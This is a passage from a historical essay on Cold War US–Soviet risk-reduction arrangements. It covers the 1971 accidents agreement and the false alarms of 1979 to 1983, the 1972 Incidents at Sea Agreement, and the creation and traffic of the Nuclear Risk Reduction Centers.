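The remaining articles mostly cover procedure. Article 6 makes the Hotline the main channel for urgent messages and lets the governments choose how to send the rest. An urgent report about a radar fault would therefore go over a link reserved for heads of government, which might discourage officials from sending it unless the problem was very serious. A 1987 protocol, reproduced by the United Nations, moved the launch notices to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers but not the reports of accidents and warning-system problems under Articles 2 and 3.

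Article 7 provides for consultations on how the agreement is working "as mutually agreed", with no fixed schedule. The governments partly made up for this in December 1972 by creating the Standing Consultative Commission, a permanent US–Soviet body to handle questions about the SALT agreements. Its work also covered the 1971 agreement. Article 8 gives the agreement unlimited duration.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

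On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from an attack simulation had entered the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board. Within minutes, officers checked directly with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles.

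Newspapers soon reported the alarm, and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote privately to President Carter that the error was extremely dangerous and that there should be no mistakes in such matters. The American reply rejected his account of the incident. Brezhnev was reacting to press coverage, so Washington had probably not reported the alarm to him first.

Read literally, Article 3 probably did not require the United States to report the false alarm of 9 November. The article covers the detection of unidentified objects, and the radars and satellites detected nothing that day. The missiles existed only in the computer data. It is also unnatural to call a mistake by the system's own operators "interference". A Soviet lawyer could answer that officers at NORAD saw what looked like missiles and could not yet know that they were simulated. If "detection" excludes such cases, the article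 does not apply to one of the most dangerous failures of a warning system. This broader reading fits the purpose of the agreement better, but it stretches the wording.

The alarms of June 1980 are even harder to fit under Article 3. NORAD's computers continuously sent other command posts test messages reporting zero missiles detected. On 3 June a faulty computer chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos, and screens at the Strategic Air Command showed hundreds of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the alarm was false. The fault caused another alarm three days later. Here too the sensors had detected no objects, and the cause was a broken part.

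Article 5 may fit both years better. Soviet intelligence might have noticed American bombers preparing to take off or a command plane in the air, with no way of knowing why. If a false alarm counts as an "unexplained nuclear incident", the United States had to act in a way that reduced the risk of misinterpretation, which it could do by standing its forces down quickly. Telling Moscow about the alarm would also have helped, but Article 5 makes this optional.

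The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 comes closer to the situation Article 3 covers. The Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched one ICBM and then several more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the command center near Moscow, judged that the warning was false, partly because a real American attack would probably involve far more missiles. Investigators later concluded that this time the sensors had detected something real, sunlight reflected from high clouds, and the system had misidentified it as the flames of missile engines. The alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, when US–Soviet relations were very bad.

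The 1983 false alarm became widely known only in the 1990s, through accounts by former Soviet officers. Moscow therefore probably did not report it to Washington at the time, although a confidential message could have stayed secret. Soviet leaders could have argued that no risk of war remained once Petrov and his colleagues had dismissed the warning. They also had a strong reason not to report it, because doing so would have revealed to the United States that sunlight could trigger false warnings from Soviet satellites.

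A message after a false alarm could still be useful. It could explain why forces had gone on alert and confirm that they had returned to normal, which is roughly what Brezhnev needed to know in 1979. A government risks less by sending this message than by sending one during the alarm, since it can describe the outcome without revealing how its sensors work. But no article of the 1971 agreement clearly requires a report on an alarm that has ended.

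### The loss of the submarine K-219

The Soviet Union was more forthcoming in October 1986. On 3 October, seawater leaked into a missile tube on K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles northeast of Bermuda. The water reacted with the missile's fuel, causing an explosion and a fire. The Soviet government informed the US government the next day, and the Soviet news agency TASS announced the accident. The submarine sank on 6 October.

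The explosion involved missile fuel, not a warhead, and the Soviet government said there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. If that was right, the accident probably did not meet the conditions of Article 2, which require a possible detonation of a nuclear weapon. Article 5 fits better because, although the crew knew roughly what had happened, an American observer who saw an explosion on a missile submarine fairly close to the United States might have been alarmed. Moscow reduced the risk of alarm by explaining the accident, which Article 5 encourages but does not require.

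Moscow may have had reasons other than the agreement for sending the message. Foreign governments had harshly criticized the Soviet Union that spring for its slow reporting of the Chernobyl disaster. On 26 September, a week before the fire, Moscow had signed a new international convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Gorbachev was about to meet Reagan in Reykjavik, on 11 October. The US Navy could hardly have missed a burning submarine on the surface, so keeping quiet would have gained Moscow very little. A reference to the agreement in the message, or in the records of the officials who decided to send it, would be better evidence of the agreement's influence.

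## How did two rival navies agree on rules in 1972, and did incidents at sea decline?

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 25 May 1972 set rules for how American and Soviet captains and pilots should behave around each other. Their warships met constantly, whereas the Accidents Measures Agreement covered events that almost never happen. The two navies could agree because the Soviets set aside their demand for a fixed minimum distance between ships. Dangerous incidents probably became rarer afterwards, but most of the evidence is testimony from American officers and officials, and the counts are too rough to confirm a decline.

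### Confrontations from 1945 to 1968

For the first fifteen years after the Second World War, most of the danger was in the air. Soviet fighters attacked American aircraft that flew near, and sometimes over, Soviet territory to locate radars. More than a hundred American and Soviet aviators died between 1945 and 1960, according to the naval historian David Winkler (quoted in Hampton Roads Naval Museum, 2018). American fighters also shot down a Soviet passenger plane in July 1953 (McKinney, 2019, reviewing Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea*). These clashes became much less common once American satellites could do the reconnaissance.

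In July 1960 the American submarine George Washington fired a ballistic missile from underwater, and the Soviet Union gave its navy a higher priority in response. It first sent out unarmed spy ships disguised as trawlers, which maneuvered aggressively around American aircraft carriers. From the mid-1960s Soviet warships operated on all the world's oceans. Their crews aimed weapons at American ships, fired flares, shone searchlights and steered dangerously close to carriers that were launching aircraft or taking on supplies.

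The Americans did much the same. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who headed the US Navy from 1970 to 1974, called it "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken". He had played it himself against a Soviet frigate in the Baltic in 1962, and he admitted that official American statements always blamed the Russians. His Soviet counterpart, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, complained that American warplanes flew low over Soviet ships and followed cargo ships to intimidate them.

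On 10 May 1967 the American destroyer Walker, which was hunting submarines in the Sea of Japan, collided with a Soviet destroyer. The next day another Soviet destroyer hit the Walker. Washington protested both times, and Gerald Ford, the House Republican leader, proposed that the government consider letting the Navy fire when Soviet ships challenged it in this way. President Johnson's administration instead proposed talks on 16 April 1968, according to a paper by Winkler in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996), though the Federation of American Scientists dates the proposal to March. In May a Soviet plane crashed near the American carrier Essex, but Moscow still did not accept the offer.

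### Why Moscow accepted in November 1970

On 10 November 1970, Georgi Korniyenko of the Soviet foreign ministry told Boris Klosson, the American chargé d'affaires in Moscow, that his government was ready to talk. The evening before, a Soviet destroyer had collided with the British aircraft carrier Ark Royal in the Mediterranean, and Soviet sailors had died. Klosson thought the collision might have prompted the decision. Winkler disagrees, arguing that no government bureaucracy reacts that quickly.

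Klosson also suggested that Moscow wanted to make up for its treatment of an American general, Edward Scherrer, whose plane had strayed into Soviet Armenia during a storm in October. The Soviets had held him and his companions for almost three weeks. This may explain why Moscow replied that day, but not why it wanted the talks.

Winkler collects several longer-term motives. A senior Soviet captain described one in Leningrad in October 1971, when he took an American delegate, Robert Congdon, aside. The captain explained that the Soviet fleet had grown so fast that it had put officers in their early thirties in command of its new missile cruisers. He said the navy worried that some of them lacked the maturity and skill to handle ships safely, and it wanted some controls. Congdon paraphrased this from memory two decades later, so the details may be unreliable.

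The Soviet merchant fleet had also grown, from two million deadweight tons at the end of the war to more than thirteen million by the early 1970s, and would have been an easy target for Western navies. Steve Kime, a former American naval attaché in Moscow, thought the Soviet Navy wanted recognition. It was much weaker than the US Navy in a conventional war, but an agreement would oblige the Americans to treat it as an equal.

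The explanation about young captains seems the most persuasive, because the Soviet Union asked for a fixed minimum distance, which is the easiest rule for an inexperienced captain to follow. But the motives are compatible, and Winkler's evidence for all of them comes mostly from American sources.

### Two rounds of talks

To prepare for the talks, the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971) ordered a study in February 1971 of the military and intelligence factors and the interests of American allies. The first round took place in Moscow that October, probably in the middle of the month. Winkler places it then, with the Americans visiting Leningrad on the weekend of 16–17 October. Richard Moss, a historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, places it in the same week as the two governments' announcement, on 12 October, of Nixon's visit to Moscow. The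 Federation of American Scientists' date of 1 October is therefore probably wrong.

John Warner, then Under Secretary of the Navy, led the American delegation. He was a civilian, but the two navies largely ran the talks. Soviet officers who met the Americans at the airport promised to spare them the usual obstacles, because the Soviet Navy was running the visit. The talks concerned seamanship, so naval officers could judge whether a captain would be able to follow a proposed rule. Winkler adds that the Soviet Navy, long the lowest-ranked of the Soviet armed services, gained prestige from being the only one with a direct relationship with its American counterpart.

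The main dispute was over whether to limit how close ships and aircraft could come to each other. The Soviet delegation wanted the agreement to state a distance, but the Americans refused. American ships and planes collected intelligence by getting close to Soviet ships, and naval intelligence argued that a limit would hurt the United States more, since American ships made hundreds of visits to foreign ports, where Soviet agents could look them over. The Americans also feared setting a precedent for the law of the sea negotiations then under way. American participants later told Winkler that the Soviet proposal was probably a sincere attempt to deal with a real problem.

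The Soviets also wanted rules for encounters between aircraft, which Warner had no authority to discuss. The two delegation heads therefore signed an understanding *ad referendum*, meaning it still needed their governments' approval. Sonnenfeldt (1971), *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, a White House memorandum to Henry Kissinger, reports Warner's view that Moscow would withhold final approval until a second round had dealt with aircraft.

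On 11 November Kissinger (1971), in *National Security Study Memorandum 140*, ordered a study of whether to hold that round. He also asked what form an agreement should take, such as an understanding between the two navies or an agreement between the two governments. The binding form was therefore a choice, since the White House also had a less formal option.

The second round opened in Washington on 17 May 1972, days before Nixon left for the Moscow summit, which gave both sides a deadline. The Soviet delegation accepted general rules of conduct in place of fixed distances, and the Americans agreed that a joint committee would consider whether fixed distances were workable. Under the final text, pilots must also be careful when they approach the other side's aircraft, so Moscow got at least part of what it wanted on aircraft. Warner, by then Secretary of the Navy, and Gorshkov signed the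 agreement on 25 May.

### What captains and pilots must do

Ordinary maritime law already had rules for avoiding collisions. When two ships' paths cross, one must give way and the other must hold its course. A captain who wanted to harass a carrier could exploit this by placing his ship where the carrier had to give way, even when the carrier was launching aircraft and needed to steam steadily into the wind.

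The 1972 agreement reaffirms the ordinary rules and adds to them. Ships must stay well clear of one another and must not hinder the movements of the other side's formations. They must also keep out of the way of ships launching or landing aircraft or taking on supplies (European Leadership Network, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex*, 2016). Formations may not maneuver through areas of heavy traffic.

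Surveillance remains legal, but a ship that follows another must keep far enough away to avoid "embarrassing or endangering the ships under surveillance". Its captain has to judge what distance that requires.

The ban on simulated attacks is more precise. Crews may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine searchlights at their bridges. Pilots may not practice attacks on ships or aircraft, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them. Simulated attacks are dangerous because a captain who sees a missile launcher turn towards him cannot tell whether the other crew is bluffing, and he may have only seconds to decide how to respond.

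Other rules help each side understand what the other is doing. Ships maneuvering near each other must use standard international signals to show their intentions, and ships exercising with submarines must warn others nearby. The advance warnings of dangerous activity serve the same purpose. Since 1988, warnings of missile launches have gone through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Naval attachés handle the reports after an incident, so the navies can deal with it without involving the foreign ministries. The navies also meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

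The rules do not cover encounters between submerged submarines. The encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this to American insistence. The likely reason is secrecy, since a captain following another submarine could hardly signal his intentions or report a near miss without revealing his position. The gap is serious because these encounters involved nuclear-powered vessels that often carried nuclear weapons. In February 1992 an American and a Russian submarine collided underwater in the Barents Sea.

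The 1972 agreement protected only military ships. On 22 May 1973 the two governments signed a protocol, effective that day, that extended the ban on simulated attacks to nonmilitary ships. It did not apply all the maneuvering rules to merchant captains. The protocol fits the theory that Moscow was worried about its merchant fleet, though American merchant ships gained the same protection.

### The annual reviews

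The first review opened in Washington on 14 May 1973. Vice Admiral John Weinel, who led the American side, told his delegation not to posture, not to look for secrets and to accept that the Russians could be right. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler 2016) recounts that when the airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, Weinel joked to Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. Alekseyev calmly ordered breakfast, and afterwards praised Weinel's honesty to everyone he met.

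The reviews faced a harder test in 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The US Navy sent the landing ship Harlan County to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea, and the US counted six Soviet violations of the agreement between 11 and 18 April. Two more incidents followed, and the head of the Navy considered postponing the review planned for May. According to Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, legal adviser M. J. Cifrino argued against postponement. He said the Soviets could treat it as a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations.

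The meeting went ahead on schedule, though the Americans declined the more lavish entertainment. Their Soviet hosts were annoyed and kept pointing out that it was not the Soviet Navy that had invaded Afghanistan.

In September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, Soviet ships interfered with American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the 1972 agreement's procedure. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that the Americans had told the Soviets to "cut it out" if the agreement meant anything, "and they did". At the 1984 review, the Soviet delegation discussed its ships' conduct openly.

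The Americans changed their behavior too. Navy Secretary John Lehman told reporters in 1983 that the Soviets had complained about how American planes joined up with Soviet bombers near American exercises, and that the Navy had changed its procedures. He also said that when patterns of Soviet harassment came up at a review, "those practices stopped".

### Did incidents decline?

Lehman said in 1985 that the number of incidents was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". Winkler agrees that incidents dropped substantially in the agreement's first decade. Neither statement includes a yearly count.

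Winkler's book comes closest to providing a count, but its totals can't confirm that American–Soviet incidents fell after the agreement, or show by how much. Bogart, in *Book Review*, reports that the book lists some 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972, and more than 300 reportable incidents from then until 2016. That is about nine a year before the agreement and seven a year after it, but the two totals cover different things. The earlier one includes encounters with Soviet client states and many of the air clashes of the 1950s, while the later one includes incidents with the Chinese navy. The agreement also gave each navy a reason to record incidents that it might previously have ignored.

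If they did fall, the agreement may not have been the only cause:

- **Satellites** reduced the air clashes, but around 1960, so they do not explain a fall after 1972. They do show that incidents can drop without any agreement.
- **Better political relations** probably helped in the early 1970s. But relations were very poor by 1985, when Lehman still described incidents as far below their earlier level. In the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean, according to Pedrozo (2012), and the two fleets avoided a clash.
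- **The end of the American war in Vietnam** may have mattered, since Winkler counts that war among the causes of the earlier incidents.
- **Experience** could have had a similar effect. The young Soviet captains of 1971 had more years at sea by 1980, and some of the improvement might have come anyway.

The best evidence that the agreement worked is that each navy changed its behavior after the other complained. In 1983 the harassment stopped after an American protest, and the US Navy changed its intercept procedures after a Soviet one. Vietnam and experience don't explain either change. However, the accounts come from American participants, and McKinney criticizes Winkler for using almost no Russian sources. Soviet records might show that Moscow had its own reasons for stopping the harassment.

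Pedrozo goes further, claiming that for forty years the agreement "all but eliminated" unsafe conduct. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Harlan County incidents or Winkler's list.

### Why it may have worked, and what it left alone

The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones made an early case for the agreement in "A Quiet Success for Arms Control", a 1985 article in *International Security*. He attributed its success to the navies' shared interest in avoiding accidents, their professional handling of complaints and the lack of publicity. Winkler also stresses the attaché channel and the annual meetings. Both explanations suggest that the wording of the rules mattered less than regular meetings between people who could admit mistakes without embarrassing their governments.

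Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, is more skeptical. According to a summary of his talk in the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition*, he used American records to argue that both governments cared more about reducing incidents in ways that suited their other strategic and tactical aims. In his view, the agreement did not ease tension and "merely changed the form of confrontation".

The negotiating record supports much of Zhang's argument. Washington rejected fixed distances partly to protect its intelligence collection, and kept submerged submarines out of the rules. Both navies went on following each other. But an agreement that replaces collisions with surveillance at a safer distance still reduces the risk of accidental war, even if the rivalry is as intense as before. Zhang's argument is a stronger objection to the claim that such agreements build trust between governments than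 to the claim that they prevent accidents.

### The Black Sea collisions and the 1989 agreements

The rules applied on the high seas and did not settle what ships could do in a country's coastal waters. In 1979 President Carter began a program of sending warships through waters where the United States thought other countries claimed too much control. On 12 February 1988 two American warships, the Yorktown and the Caron, sailed through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea. Washington considered this innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to cross such waters peacefully. Soviet ships deliberately bumped both American ships.

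The annual review still proved useful. That summer a Soviet admiral complained that such operations were needlessly provocative. The American representative, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and recommended that the United States back off. In September 1989, at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, the two governments published a common interpretation of the rules on innocent passage. The Soviet Union recognized the right, and the United States in effect stopped sending warships to demonstrate it in Soviet waters in the Black Sea. McKinney calls this an implicit exchange.

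The two governments also signed an *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (United Nations, 1990) in Moscow on 12 June 1989. It extended the approach from their navies to all their armed forces. It covers accidental entry into the other side's territory, dangerous use of lasers, interference with command networks, and operations in areas that both sides agree to treat with special caution. Military officers headed the negotiations for the first time, according to CISAC's *Reducing the Risk of Dangerous Military Activities*. In 1971, a civilian, Warner, had led for the United States.

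### The reviews after 2014 and 2022

The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Talks on Avoiding Accidental Clashes* reports that the navies met in November 2013, a few months before Russia annexed Crimea, and did not meet again until 2015, in Naples. They also met in 2016, 2017 and 2019, but skipped 2020 because of the pandemic. The most recent meeting appears to be the one in Moscow on 25 May 2021, described in the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

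The meetings did not prevent dangerous flying. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low past the American destroyer Donald Cook in the Baltic. In February 2017 another passed within 200 yards of the destroyer Porter in the Black Sea, at more than 500 knots. That November a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane.

Russian officials have used such disputes to reopen the 1971 argument over fixed distances. Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, who chaired the Russian parliament's defense committee, complained in 2016 that the agreement did not specify any. Moss thinks the United States should reconsider its opposition to them. Radar and satellite positioning now make distances easy to measure, and ships no longer need to be close to observe each other. A fixed limit would also help a captain decide when a fast, low pass has become a threat. The US Navy still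 prefers general rules.

The two navies held a joint ceremony for the agreement's fortieth anniversary but not for its fiftieth, which came in 2022 after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Winkler argued that the agreement mattered more in such a period, because a captain's mistake was more likely to look like an act of war. In February 2026 the two governments agreed to restore the high-level military contacts they had suspended in autumn 2021, according to gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026). It is unclear whether the naval reviews will resume as a result.

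Russia has similar agreements with many NATO members, and European governments now disagree about their value. Norway planned to hold talks with Russia on incidents at sea before the end of 2026, according to Ведомости's *Норвегия намерена обсудить с Россией безопасность на море* (2026). In October the Russian embassy in Copenhagen said that Denmark, which has no such agreement, had refused to discuss one. The embassy complained that a Danish military helicopter had flown within 10 meters of a Russian warship in June, according to Карташов's *Дания отказалась от предложения РФ по предотвращению инцидентов на море* (2026). In September a Russian corvette fired two signal flares towards another Danish helicopter.

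## How did a 1985 summit statement become the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers?

At the Geneva summit of November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed that experts should study the idea of centers for reducing nuclear risk. Less than two years later, their foreign ministers signed an agreement to set them up. The idea was older than the summit. Its American sponsors had wanted a center where American and Soviet officials would work together in a crisis, but the two governments created only a pair of offices that pass messages.

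### The senators' proposal

In 1982 Senators Sam Nunn, John Warner and Henry Jackson introduced an amendment to a defense bill that required the Defense Department to evaluate several ways to reduce the risk of nuclear confrontation, including "crisis control centers". Warner had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement ten years earlier.

Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger replied in April 1983, recommending four smaller measures, including fax machines for the Hotline, instead of a center. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1984) summarizes his department's reasons. The department considered a center shared by many countries on neutral ground infeasible, and thought it was too early to propose a US–Soviet one. It argued that Soviet staff could use the center for spying and disinformation, and that in a crisis the center might become a "cumbersome,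 extra layer" in decision-making just when speed mattered most. The center would also give Moscow a recognized channel for raising any crisis, including those that Soviet involvement would make worse, an objection that would apply even if the center worked perfectly.

Nunn and Warner had meanwhile set up their own working group, whose members were hard to dismiss as naive about the Soviet Union. They included James Schlesinger, a former Secretary of Defense; Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser; and General Richard Ellis, who had commanded the American bomber and missile forces. Another member, William Perry, had been a senior Pentagon official when a computer malfunction at NORAD falsely showed a large Soviet attack. According to *Next Steps in the Creation of an Accidental Nuclear War Prevention Center*, which describes work at Stanford in 1983, Perry outlined a center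 with two stations, one in Washington and one in Moscow, each with staff from both countries.

The working group reported on 23 November 1983. It welcomed Weinberger's four measures but argued that crises have "crucial political aspects" that better equipment alone cannot address. It wanted a center in each capital, open day and night, with direct lines to the other center and to its own government's political and military leaders. Each center would at first host liaison officers from the other side, and joint staffing would follow. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov 2023), a history whose first author was the chief American negotiator of New START, dates an interim report to several months before the scares of autumn 1983, which makes it look prescient. By the Senate committee's date, the published report came after the scares.

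In February 1984 Nunn introduced a Senate resolution supporting the centers. The State Department replied that it wanted to finish exploring the four measures first, and that together these would do much of what the senators wanted from a center. So the administration was still unwilling to propose the centers to Moscow that spring.

### From study to signature

By the following year the administration had changed its mind. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The New Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, officials refined the idea after considerable discussion and formally presented it at the Geneva summit.

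The joint statement of 21 November 1985 has two sentences on the subject (Reagan Library, 1985). In the first, the two governments agreed that their experts would look into "centers to reduce nuclear risk", with an eye to how the Geneva talks on nuclear and space weapons were going. In the second, they expressed satisfaction with recent steps such as the modernization of the Hotline. The statement did not describe the centers, set a deadline or commit either government to building them. The Federation of American Scientists writes that Reagan and Gorbachev "signed an agreement" setting up a study group, which probably overstates what they did.

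The dates below come from the U.S. Department of State. American and Soviet experts met informally in Geneva on 5–6 May and 25 August 1986. At Reykjavik that October, Reagan and Gorbachev failed to agree on deep cuts in nuclear weapons, but they expressed satisfaction with the experts' progress and agreed to open formal negotiations on the centers. The negotiators met in Geneva on 13 January and 3–4 May 1987. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, and Robert Linhard, a White House aide, led the Americans, and Ambassador Alexei Obukhov led the Soviet delegation. On 5 May, a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1987) announced that the two sides had reached agreement and would refer the text to their leaders for final approval. Shultz and Shevardnadze signed the agreement at the White House on 15 September.

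Those dates add up to six days of meetings, compared with nineteen sessions for the Hotline in 1963. The negotiators could copy the equipment from the Hotline, which had carried faxes since 1986, and they left out of the text nearly everything that might have caused a long argument.

The Geneva statement probably had its greatest effect on the Soviet side. Moscow had been unenthusiastic about a link between the two militaries in 1983 and 1984, but now it agreed to discuss something similar. Gorbachev might have accepted the centers without the statement, however. General Vladimir Medvedev, the first head of the Soviet center, later attributed Soviet acceptance to "new political thinking", Gorbachev's name for his change of course in foreign policy. The statement did not produce the idea or persuade the Reagan administration, which must have been persuaded before the summit. It did give officials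 a task that both leaders had publicly endorsed, and a second summit at which they could expect to be asked about it. But the leaders had committed themselves only to a study, and they needed a second political understanding, at Reykjavik, to turn the study into a negotiation.

### What the negotiators left out

The 1984 Senate resolution listed five things the centers could do. The 1987 agreement provided for very little of this.

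| Possible function in the Senate resolution | What the 1987 agreement provides |
|---|---|
| Discuss procedures for incidents in which third parties use nuclear weapons | Nothing |
| Keep in close contact during nuclear threats or incidents that third parties cause | Nothing specific; either side may send a voluntary message |
| Exchange information, voluntarily, on events that might help terrorists or similar groups obtain nuclear weapons | The same |
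| Exchange information on military activities that the other side might misunderstand in a crisis | Notices of certain missile launches; voluntary messages about anything else |
| Hold a dialogue on nuclear doctrines, forces and activities | Nothing; the yearly meetings deal with how the centers function |

Joint staffing disappeared in stages. The working group postponed it in 1983. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Blechman and Krepon 1986) recommended separate centers with national staffs, and would have admitted liaison officers from the other side's embassy only under escort. Barry Blechman had belonged to the working group, so at least one of its members had retreated from joint staffing before the negotiations began. The 1987 agreement does not provide for liaison officers. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan, Soviet Aide OK Modest Nuclear Accord* reported that the two sides had explored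 joint staffing and found it impractical, because the centers would also house sensitive equipment such as military communications. The Pentagon had raised essentially the same worry about espionage in 1983, and the Soviet defense ministry presumably did not want to admit American officers either.

The crisis role met a different objection, that the two governments already had channels for it. The Hotline was for heads of government, and embassies handled ordinary diplomacy. A third channel with authority to discuss a dispute could send Moscow a different message from the president's. Blechman and Krepon accepted this and wanted leaders to keep using diplomats and the Hotline in a crisis, while experts at the centers exchanged technical information, for example after an act of nuclear terrorism. In a February 1988 directive, the White House (1988) went further and ruled out any crisis management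 role for the American center.

Some American commentators suspected that the Reagan administration had narrowed the proposal to keep Congress from influencing the negotiations. Gottemoeller and Zhukov found CIA reports that suggest the Soviets narrowed it instead. At the exploratory meetings, the American delegation proposed several roles for the centers, including giving notice of military exercises, while the Soviet delegation insisted on nuclear matters only. But the reports concern what the Americans offered in Geneva, after officials in Washington had already refined the idea. Both governments probably narrowed it, at different stages and for their own reasons.

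The proposal's supporters disagreed about how much of it had been lost in the agreement. Blechman titled his 1988 article on the agreement "A Minimal Reduction of a Major Risk". Gottemoeller and Zhukov reply that passing notices was always the core of the idea. Blechman's own earlier writing supports this view, since he and Michael Krepon wrote in 1986 that most of the centers' work would be technical and would take place before any crisis. That is a fair description of the 1986 plan, but it fits the 1983 report less well, because that group had faulted the administration for relying on technical measures.

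### The agreement and its two protocols

The agreement has seven short articles. Each government must establish a center in its capital, under its own control, and use it to send the notifications listed in the first protocol. The two governments can change the list as they reach new agreements. They may staff their centers "as they deem appropriate", so long as the centers function normally. The agreement doesn't specify opening hours. The 24-hour watch in Washington comes from the 1988 White House directive.

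Under the first protocol, the centers took over the launch notices already required by the 1971 and 1972 agreements. Each side may also send other messages "as a display of good will". All traffic is confidential unless the two governments agree otherwise, so a government can admit something embarrassing without doing so in public. The protocol did not require notice of large bomber exercises, although the Los Angeles Times wrote that the centers would give it. A later agreement on major strategic exercises added that requirement.

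In *Letter dated 8 March 1988 addressed to the President of the Conference*, the American delegate Friedersdorf (1988) sent the full text of the agreement to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Most of the second protocol is about equipment, and it follows the Hotline's arrangements for languages, encryption and matching fax machines. Two satellite circuits connect the centers, one through Intelsat and the other through the Soviet Statsionar system, and each carries 4,800 bits per second in both directions at once. Operators arrange transmissions over a separate text line, the orderwire, and a printer records their messages. As with the 1984 Hotline upgrade, the Soviet Union paid for the equipment it received.

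President Reagan's directive placed the American center in the State Department, as the Senate committee had wanted, under a director with the rank of assistant secretary. The Defense Department supplied a deputy staff director. Seventeen people ran the center from a room on the seventh floor, with a communications specialist and a Russian linguist on every shift. The Soviet government put its center in the Ministry of Defense.

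### How treaties filled the link

Under its first protocol alone, the link would have carried very little. Within months, the INF Treaty required the two governments to use the centers to exchange data on their missiles, report the movement and destruction of those missiles, and arrange the arrival of inspectors. In April 1988 the directors of the two centers met in Washington to settle the message formats, and the governments eventually agreed on more than three dozen. The Soviet center also took charge of inspections and of escorting American inspectors, a combination of roles that Medvedev thought worked better.

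The centers exchanged 1,800 messages in their first year, or about five a day. By the American center's tenth anniversary, it had sent and received 15,000 notifications in support of nearly 20 agreements, according to the State Department official Eric Newsom. The American center started with a single link to Moscow and later added others, for treaties on chemical and conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones, according to the State Department. It has had direct links with Ukraine and Kazakhstan since the 1990s. In 2013 Washington and Moscow added notices about cyber incidents. In 2021 the American center became the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center.

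New START produced by far the most traffic between the two capitals, over 25,000 notifications by early 2023. Jody Daniel, the American center's director, gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov these yearly figures:

| Year | New START notifications from Russia | New START notifications to Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,035 | 1,172 |
| 2018 | 941 | 1,479 |
| 2019 | 854 | 1,514 |
| 2020 | 825 | 1,295 |
| 2021 | 677 | 1,027 |
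| 2022 | 891 | 1,182 |

Inspections under the treaty stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, but the messages continued. They increased in 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Blechman and Krepon had hoped in 1986 that the centers would shield risk reduction from the ups and downs of US–Soviet relations, and to this extent they did.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge that the figures don't show that the centers made war less likely. Most of the messages reported routine changes in each side's missiles and bombers. But the officials who handle such messages every day know the equipment and the formats, and would quickly notice if the line failed. In 1967, by contrast, the American Secretary of Defense did not know where the US Hotline terminal was.

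### Messages that no treaty required

On 11 September 2001, the United States put its forces on high alert after the terrorist attacks. It needed to tell Moscow why, but the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Richard Armitage, the Deputy Secretary of State, sent a message through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center reporting the alert level and adding, "This is not directed at Russia, this is due to current emergency situations." Gottemoeller and Zhukov present this as a success for the channel.

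The message reached an open office whose staff knew what to do with it, as the centers were meant to ensure. It is less clear whether the message prevented anything, since the whole world could see why American forces were on alert, and Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President Bush that day. The episode still suggests that the goodwill clause was worth having. The senators' working group had worried that terrorists might set off a crisis between the superpowers, and although the negotiators dropped that subject from the list of notices, the clause allowed Armitage to send the message anyway.

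In January 1995, Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket that Russia's warning system picked up as a possible threat, and President Yeltsin put his strategic forces on high alert. The Norwegians had told the Russian Foreign Ministry about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice sent through the Russian risk reduction center would have reached them.

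It might have, because that center is in the Ministry of Defense. But Norway was not a party to the 1987 agreement and had followed the existing procedure. The failure happened inside the Russian government, where an official received the notice but did not pass it on to the people who needed it. A better link between two countries does not fix that by itself. Someone at the receiving end also has to know which colleagues need each kind of message and be able to reach them at any hour.

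### The link since 2023

Russia suspended New START in February 2023. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) cites, among other reasons, problems with how the treaty was working. The United States voluntarily kept sending its notifications until June 2023, hoping that Russia would return to the treaty.

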